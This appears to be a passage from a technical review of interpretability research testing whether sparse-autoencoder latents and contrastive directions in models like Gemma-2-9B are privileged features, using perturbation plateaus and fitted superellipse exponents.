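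The breadth of the concept also matters. Switching to Mandarin changes nearly every word the model might write next, so it should move the late-layer activations a long way. A latent for a narrow concept might cross its threshold just as early but have a small effect, which would look like a longer plateau on a plot of L2 distance. Dividing each curve by its own maximum would help distinguish a small effect from a later threshold, and so would testing contrastive directions for narrow concepts, such as two kinds of punctuation.

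### Erasing English while adding Mandarin

The contrastive directions may also have an advantage similar to the one that Lee and Heimersheim found when a direction subtracts the base activation. The following is an argument from geometry, not a result that anyone has reported. Write an English activation as $x = \mu_E + a$, where $\mu_E$ is the mean English activation and $a$ is whatever is particular to the prompt. Adding $t$ times the contrastive direction before scaling gives

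$$x + t(\mu_M - \mu_E) = (1-t)\,\mu_E + t\,\mu_M + a$$

where $\mu_M$ is the mean Mandarin activation. The push fades out what the prompt shares with other English text while it brings in Mandarin. A latent for Mandarin would only do the second, and a difference between two random texts does neither in a systematic way.

Rotating the activation $x$ at constant length doesn't remove this advantage, because the rotation discards only the part of the push that is parallel to $x$. If the English-specific part of $x$ makes up a tenth of its squared length and is perpendicular to the rest, the rotation discards only a tenth of the squared length of a push against that part.

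As in 2024, the remedy would be to build the direction from two sets that don't include the base. For example, one could push activations from English prompts along the difference between Mandarin and German. If the response still began early, erasing English would not explain it.

### What the latents' failure shows

The choice of latents also makes the main comparison hard to interpret. The researchers used latents that were already highly active on the prompt, but the threshold theory also predicts a long plateau for an all-or-nothing feature that is already present. Latents from the opposite side are a better test, since pushing an English prompt along a Mandarin latent should switch something on. They gave similar results, which is the strongest evidence against SAE latents.

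A concept direction and a latent may differ in scope. After only two layers, many latents probably respond to individual tokens, so an SAE might represent Mandarin with hundreds of latents for particular characters. Perturbing activations along one of these latents' directions would be like adding a single Chinese character to the context. The SAE would lack a latent for Mandarin in general, but its character latents could still be features.

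A more direct comparison would use the latent closest to the contrastive direction. For refusal, the best latent Kissane and colleagues found in their chat SAE worked slightly better than the contrastive direction. If a latent like that left the plateau early, the failure in the March study would apply to typical latents but not to all of them. It would also be useful to test stable and unstable latents separately, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them had very different effects.

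The contrastive directions also began with an advantage, because researchers already knew that pushing along such directions can change a model's behaviour. The start of the response matched the start of the Mandarin output, which suggests that the test measured much the same thing as steering. The test is therefore better evidence for the second sense of "real" than for the third.

The March study shows that typical latents of these SAEs have no more effect than differences between random texts. Lee and Heimersheim had found the same for some SAEs on GPT-2, and the March study extends the result to three newer models. But a comparison between broad concepts and narrow latents can't show whether the latents are features. Comparing latents with mixtures of the same latents would avoid this problem. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made that comparison in June 2026, and the result favoured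 the latents.

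## Testing whether directions are privileged over their mixtures, June 2026

Heimersheim and Mendel predicted in 2024 that a push along one feature should leave the plateau sooner than an equally long push spread over several. In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by taking pairs of directions and comparing pushes along either one with pushes along mixtures of the two. They summarised the result for each pair in an exponent, $p$. If $p$ is 2, mixtures and pure directions need equally long pushes to leave the plateau. If $p$ is larger, mixtures need a longer push, as one would expect from a model that suppresses interference but lets single features through.

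### The response model

The exponent comes from an assumption about how later layers respond to a perturbation $\delta$. With $d_i$ again the unit vector along feature $i$, the assumed response is

$$R(\delta) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\lvert\langle d_i,\delta\rangle\rvert^{p}\Big)$$

The weight $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to feature $i$, and $F$ converts the sum into a distance between late-layer activations. The exponent $p$ determines how the components of a push add up. If two perpendicular features each have a weight of 1, a push of length 1 along either gives a sum of 1. An even mixture of the same length has a component of 0.71 along each, so the sum is still 1 at $p=2$ but only 0.5 at $p=4$. As $p$ grows, the largest component dominates the sum. In the limit, a push has no effect until its component along some feature crosses that feature's threshold.

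To estimate $p$ for a pair of directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did the following:

1. They removed the part of each direction parallel to the base activation $x$ and made the two perpendicular to each other, which gives unit vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$.
2. They formed mixtures $v(\varphi) = \cos\varphi\; e_1 + \sin\varphi\; e_2$. At $\varphi = 0°$ this is the first direction, at 90° the second, and at 45° an even mixture.
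3. They rotated $x$ towards $v(\varphi)$ by an angle $\theta$ at constant length and measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer. They did this for a fixed set of five-token web texts and took the median.
4. They recorded the plateau-breaking angle $\theta(\varphi)$, the smallest rotation at which this median passed a threshold.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set a separate threshold for each pair, at a fraction of the largest response that both pure directions reach. They first tried a single threshold for all directions, but the least sensitive ones never reached it and the most sensitive crossed it at very small angles.

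The rotated activation has components $\lVert x\rVert\sin\theta\cos\varphi$ along $e_1$ and $\lVert x\rVert\sin\theta\sin\varphi$ along $e_2$. If no other feature contributes much, the plateau breaks when the weighted sum of their $p$-th powers reaches a fixed level. The plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, determine the two weights. Substituting them gives

$$\left(\frac{\sin\theta(\varphi)\cos\varphi}{\sin\theta_1}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{\sin\theta(\varphi)\sin\varphi}{\sin\theta_2}\right)^{p} = 1$$

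This is the equation of a superellipse. In coordinates rescaled by $\sin\theta_1$ and $\sin\theta_2$, it is a circle at $p=2$ and bulges towards a square as $p$ increases. The exponent for that pair is the value of $p$ that best fits the measured angles by least squares.

### The measured exponents

The main experiments perturb layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. The 33 contrastive directions cover 14 concepts (such as wealth, honesty and verb tense), ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Of the 528 possible pairs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the 318 with a cosine similarity below 0.1, because making a strongly overlapping pair perpendicular would distort the directions. They also tested the decoder directions of 33 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, choosing the ones most active on 10,000 web texts. Finally, they tested MELBO directions, which are found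 by searching for large effects on a later layer.

The three controls were isotropic random directions, the leading directions from principal component analysis (PCA), along which activations vary most, and random-difference directions, which were the strictest control. Each random-difference direction is the average difference between many randomly paired activations. It resembles a contrastive direction, except that the pairs have no concept in common.

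The last column of the table uses each mean exponent to show how much more push an even mixture needs than either pure direction, when the two pure directions are equally sensitive. Setting $\varphi$ to 45° in the superellipse equation gives a factor of $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$.

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median $p$ | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6% |
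| SAE latents, most active | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |
| Independent thresholds (theory) | ∞ | – | – | 41% |

The contrastive directions and the SAE latents are clearly separate from all three controls. The evidence for the MELBO directions is weaker because their interval overlaps with those of the controls. The latents' exponents can't be explained by alignment with the directions in which activations vary most, because the PCA directions have exponents close to 2. Lee had suspected in 2024 that some latents have large effects only because of this alignment.

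The effect is small, though. If two equally sensitive directions each break the plateau at 20°, an even mixture breaks it at 21.3° with the contrastive exponent and at 20.9° with the exponent for SAE latents. If each feature had its own independent threshold, the mixture would break it at 28.9°. That model therefore describes Gemma's response to these directions poorly, even if it correctly predicts that mixtures need a larger angle.

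Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that superellipses fit well, with a median error of at most 2% in every condition. This is less reassuring for SAE latents, because a superellipse with $p = 2.28$ departs from a circle by only about 2.3% on average, so an error near 2% would be almost as large as the effect. The better evidence for a departure from a circle is that many pairs deviate in the same direction.

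They also checked that steering the model with mixed concepts produces sensible text. When they steered towards poverty after "The other day I met someone who", the model described a man too poor to buy food. Steering towards the female end of the gender direction produced a description of a girl with earrings, and combining the two produced one of a homeless woman. They point out that getting readable text by steering along a direction doesn't establish that the direction is a feature.

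### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

At $p=2$, the sum in the response model is a quadratic form:

$$\sum_i w_i \langle d_i,\delta\rangle^2 = \delta^\top A\,\delta, \qquad A = \sum_i w_i\, d_i d_i^\top$$

The matrix $A$ has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the residual stream has dimensions. Under superposition there are far more features than dimensions, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that a quadratic form can't privilege them all. For example, with equal weights, the squared components of a unit push along the three features at 120° in a plane add up to 1.5 whichever way the push points in that plane, so the response is the same in all of those directions.

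The argument holds, and the restriction is tighter than a count of dimensions suggests. Among pushes of equal length, a quadratic form has only one peak, apart from its mirror image and exact ties. If feature 1 is the peak, tilting a push from feature 2 towards feature 1 always increases the response. With $p>2$ and perpendicular features, every feature is a peak whatever its weight. Tilting a push away from a feature by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces that feature's contribution to the response in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, while the other features add only an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^p$, which is much smaller. Each such peak is the kind of local maximum of sensitivity that Heimersheim and Mendel wanted to find.

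But the paper also sets a stronger condition for error correction, that every feature be more responsive than every direction that isn't a feature. An exponent of 2 can't meet this condition, and neither can 2.42 if some features are much more sensitive than others. At 2.42, an even mixture of two sensitive features needs a push only 6% longer than either feature does alone, so the mixture is more responsive than any third feature whose plateau is more than 6% longer than theirs. Sensitivities vary by far more than 6%, which is why the single threshold failed.

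Large overlaps between features are another difficulty. In the plane with three features and equal weights, the sum at $p=3$ is 1.25 along a feature but 1.30 along a direction perpendicular to one of them. The features stand out only when $p$ is above 4. Real features presumably overlap much less, but there are many more of them, and the superellipse equation includes only two.

To estimate the effect of this neglect, suppose Gemma's 3,584-dimensional residual stream has 16,384 equally weighted features (the number of latents in the SAE) in random directions. At $p = 2.42$, a unit push along one feature contributes 1 to the sum through that feature and about 0.97 through its small overlaps with all the others. This background is about the same for a mixture, so a mixture needs only 3% more push than a single feature to reach the same sum, and the fit would return an exponent near 2.2. The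 true exponent would have to be about 2.7 to produce a fitted value of 2.42. If the model does have that many features, the published exponents understate how strongly it privileges each one.

An exponent above 2 doesn't imply superposition, because perpendicular features with their own thresholds would also produce one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say they cannot directly show that computation in superposition happens, only that it would require the kind of error correction they found evidence for. They tested only 33 contrastive directions and 33 latents, far fewer than the stream has dimensions. The SAE has over four times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, so if a random sample of them had exponents clearly above 2, that would be hard to explain without superposition.

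### Latents that merge features

The exponent does not always distinguish a single feature from a combination of features. Suppose colours and shapes are separate features, each with a threshold at 0.5, and an SAE has learned one latent for "red square" and another for "blue circle". A push along the "red square" latent splits evenly between red and square, so it crosses their thresholds at a length of 0.71. An even mixture of the two latents splits between four features and must reach a length of 1 to cross their thresholds. The mixture therefore needs a 41% longer push than either latent alone, the same increase as for a mixture of two true features. This match holds at any exponent. Two latents that each merge several features therefore pass the test as easily as two true features do, provided they merge different ones.

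Random directions fail the test because each contains a little of every feature. A mixture of two random directions spreads the push over no more features than either direction alone, so it has about the same effect. An exponent above 2 is therefore evidence that each direction is concentrated on relatively few features, and that the two directions in a pair involve mostly different ones. This result suggests that SAE latents are much closer to the model's units than random directions are, but it doesn't show that any latent is a unit.

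An experimenter trying to expose the "red square" latent as a mixture would have to pair it with a direction that contains the same features in another proportion, such as red minus square. An even mixture of the two is pure red, which breaks the plateau sooner than either, and the exponent falls below 2. An experimenter who didn't know the features in advance would have to try many partners for each latent. The contrastive directions have the same problem, since the difference between English and Mandarin text may combine several features.

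The random-difference control may also be easier to beat than it looks, because each of its directions averages many differences and so involves many features. By the estimates used for GPT-2, the difference between just two activations should involve only a few hundred features, and two such differences would share few of them. If the theory is right, these single differences should have exponents above 2 even though none of them is a feature.

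### When two effects partly cancel

Another possible explanation for an exponent above 2 needs no thresholds at all. Two pushes might have effects on the later layers that partly cancel, in which case a mixture would have to be longer to produce the same total change. In the rescaled coordinates, a quadratic response to two such pushes follows

$$X^2 + Y^2 + 2\kappa XY = 1$$

where $\kappa$ is the cosine of the angle between their effects. This is a tilted ellipse. The sweep from $e_1$ to $e_2$ only mixes the directions with positive weights, and there a tilted ellipse with negative $\kappa$ looks much like a superellipse with $p>2$. A cosine of −0.11 would cost an even mixture the same 6% as an exponent of 2.42, and −0.08 would match the result for SAE latents.

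This explanation is unlikely for contrastive directions, because their signs are arbitrary. A gender direction, for example, could point from male to female or the other way. Effects should therefore reinforce each other about as often as they cancel, and the median exponent should stay near 2, but it is 2.30. This argument is weaker for SAE latents, which have a natural sign. Reversing one direction in each pair and repeating the fit would test the explanation. If it is correct, effects that cancelled would now reinforce each other and push the exponent below 2, whereas under the response model the exponent would not change.

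### Rotations, ablations and other models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested how the exponent changes as a direction moves away from a candidate feature. They tilted each direction in 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards its own random perpendicular direction, using four sets of random targets. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0 as the tilt grew to 90°.

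The smooth decline is reassuring about the measurement, but it adds little to the comparison with random directions, because its endpoints are the two cases already in the table. It also doesn't show that the contrastive directions are the best among nearby directions, because a tilt towards a random direction adds a small amount of every feature. Tilting each of the two directions towards a different single feature would leave the exponent unchanged, for the same reason that "red square" passes.

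The results for contrastive directions persisted when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the experiment. They added vectors instead of rotating, perturbed layers 5, 10 and 20, measured at layers 30 and 35, and replaced the L2 distance with cosine distance or KL divergence. They also halved and doubled the threshold, perturbed another token position, and took base activations from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia and computer code. They repeated the experiment in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout, which corresponds to an extra push of 4 to 9%.

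This makes it very unlikely that the contrastive result is an accident of one model or one metric. The SAE result lacks such support because it rests on 33 latents from one SAE at one layer of one model. Those latents are the most active 0.2% of the dictionary, and they may be unusual in ways that improve their results. For instance, Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that recur across random seeds matter more to GPT-2's predictions than latents that don't, and very active latents might well be among those that recur.

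Choosing latents that are often active on web text also tests the theory less directly. The theory's clearest prediction is about features absent from the starting text, and these latents are probably already active in many of the starting texts.

### A network with known features

The features in Gemma are not known, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried their method on a toy network whose features are known. The network comes from *A tale of three theories* (Vaintrob, 2026), which studies how small networks learn to remove noise from sparse inputs. The network's input is a list of $d$ numbers, two of which are 1 and the rest 0, plus random noise. Its task is to return the list without the noise. Its hidden layer has fewer than $d$ neurons, so it has to handle the features in superposition.

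In Vaintrob's trained networks, the weights into the hidden layer clustered around zero and about ±1.5. They still varied around those values with effectively unlimited training data, because so many features can't all be perpendicular in so few dimensions. Vaintrob chose the activation function and a rebalanced loss partly to make the theory tractable. With ordinary squared error, the network could do nearly as well by returning zero everywhere, since almost every number in the correct output is zero.

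Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a simplified version that they did not train in the usual way. They filled the encoder matrix $E$ with random entries of 0, 1 and −1, used its transpose as the decoder, and fitted only two numbers, the scales $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$:

$$y = c_{\text{out}}\, E^\top \tanh^3(c_{\text{in}}\, E x)$$

The $\tanh^3$ function corrects errors by nearly eliminating weak interference while preserving much of a strong signal. It reduces an input of 0.1 to about 0.001, but an input of 1 only to 0.44.

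In networks with 1,024 neurons and 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, pushes along pairs of absent features gave exponents between 3 and 3.4. The exponent was highest in the network with the most features. In one example with 8,192 features, a push along either of two features broke the plateau at a length of about 4.1 to 4.3, compared with 4.7 for an even mixture of the two and 5.9 for a typical random direction. When the researchers rotated the feature directions towards random ones, the exponent fell to 2, the same value as in Gemma.

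The toy network therefore shows that the procedure works when error correction is present. The researchers built the suppression of small inputs into the activation function, so the network can't show that training produces error correction. They put little weight on the particular exponents because the network has two layers, all-or-nothing features and an unusual nonlinearity.

They use the toy model to argue that the exponents measured in language models are probably too low. Rotating a true feature direction until its cosine with the original was about 0.8 reduced the toy exponent to between 2.3 and 2.6. If contrastive directions are off by a similar amount, the true features could have a much higher exponent than the measured 2.3. This is possible, but it assumes that the errors in contrastive directions resemble random noise. If a contrastive direction is off because it includes a few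 extra features, its exponent might not be too low.

### Why the March and June results can both be right

In March 2026, *Finding features in transformers* reported that SAE latents behave much like random directions, and called this evidence against SAEs finding the features that a model computes with. Ferreira da Silva worked on both that study and the June one, and both perturbed layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. The March study measured how far one has to push along a direction before the model responds. The June study divides out that distance and tests whether one has to push further along a mixture of two directions than along the directions themselves.

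The table below shows how the same model could produce both results. The angles for pure directions are invented for illustration, and those for mixtures follow from the mean exponents.

| Directions | Pure direction leaves the plateau | Even mixture leaves the plateau | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 15° | 16.0° | 2.42 |
| SAE latents | 40° | 42.1° | 2.28 |
| Random-difference | 40° | 40.4° | 2.05 |

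Contrastive directions stand out and latents do not when only the pure directions are plotted, but fitting exponents groups the latents with the contrastive directions. The March study had no mixtures of latents, so it could not have detected a two-degree difference between a latent and a mixture.

This removes the contradiction but leaves a question for the theory, which predicts that features leave the plateau early and before their mixtures do. One possible answer is that differences between texts are a hard baseline to beat on timing, so a latent for a single narrow feature could take just as long to have a visible effect and still have an exponent above 2. Another is that the latents merge features, which delays the response without changing the exponent.

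The two studies also chose latents differently. The March study got similar results with three selection methods, one of them random, whereas the June study used one fixed set of very active latents. Measuring both quantities for the same latents would show whether those with high exponents also respond early. This needs no new method, because every fit already records the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions.

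The March conclusion about SAEs was too strong, because a latent can respond late and still be privileged over its mixtures. But the June test did not include typical latents, so it doesn't establish the opposite conclusion for them.

### Other explanations for the plateau

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus might come from general learned robustness instead of error correction. They argue that their main result would hold either way, because candidate features would still have higher exponents than the controls. If the plateaus have another cause, the exponents still show that the model treats some directions preferentially, but they no longer support computation in superposition in particular.

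They also call the data-manifold explanation broadly consistent with their observations. If it is right, there might be no fixed feature directions to find. The design gives some evidence against an extreme version, in which the privileged directions change completely from one activation to the next. Each fit applies the same two directions to many different texts, and a fixed pair would be unlikely to stand out in the median if that version were true. A stronger test would fit each text separately and check how much the exponents vary.

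### Using the exponent to find features

If only features had high exponents, researchers could search for the directions with the highest exponents and do without an SAE. The March study had proposed such a search. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried it in preliminary experiments that they haven't published in detail. Maximising the exponent led to directions that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that an exponent above 2 seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. For example, the search could find directions that combine separate groups of features.

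A related search on GPT-2 small ended in much the same way. *In search of natural features*, a later post by a coauthor of the paper by Hänni and colleagues, scores a direction $v$ by how much more an MLP layer amplifies it when it is strongly present in the activation $x$ than when it is not. In outline, with $J$ the Jacobian of the layer at $x$ and $\tau$ a threshold, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v^\top J v \,\big|\, \langle v,x\rangle > \tau\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[v^\top J v \,\big|\, \langle v,x\rangle \le \tau\big]$$

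A linear layer scores zero because it amplifies every input equally. Random directions also scored about zero, the directions of real activations scored higher, and SAE latents scored higher still. In one SAE with general and specific latents, the general ones averaged 0.140 and the specific ones 0.104. The higher scores for latents support the June finding with a different method, since they suggest that the model responds to latents more like thresholded signals than it does to activations as a whole.

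However, the latents were not even approximate peaks of the score. Starting from more than 100,000 tokens, the search always climbed to one of the same four directions, which were associated with the word "the", spaces, the middles of words and abstract nouns. More complicated versions of the score had up to about 100 peaks. The post's author doubts that most of these directions are features in the usual sense, and thinks the most likely deflationary explanation is that they mostly reflect PCA structure. The experiments are preliminary and took about a week, and an AI system wrote much of the code.

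The same post calls the June paper one of the first really strong pieces of evidence that SAE latents reflect the model's own algorithm and not just its data. That seems generous for 33 latents. The post also describes a rough attempt to repeat the perturbation experiment in GPT-2 XL, using peaks of the new score instead of SAE latents. The plateau around an activation was far from circular and sometimes had inward dents. A superellipse with $p$ above 2 has no dents, so this shape differs from an ellipse in a different way than the June paper reports. The author adds that PCA effects may explain part of it.

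The most informative follow-up so far, described in *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform*, had a negative result. It applied the test to J-lens directions, which come from an Anthropic method that assigns a direction to each token in the vocabulary. The experiment perturbed layer 36 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. It needed pairs of directions with little overlap, which were easy to find among 1,200 Chinese words. Only one English pair met the usual overlap limit of 0.1, so the researchers raised the limit to 0.25 for English.

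In 100 pairs of Chinese words, the exponents showed no evidence that the model privileges the J-lens directions, while contrastive directions in the same model again had exponents above 2. Ferreira da Silva trusted the J-lens somewhat less as a result, since the test seemed to separate features from other directions, but he also trusted the test less, since the J-lens had otherwise seemed to work well. Without known features in a language model, such a disagreement can't show whether the test or the J-lens is wrong.
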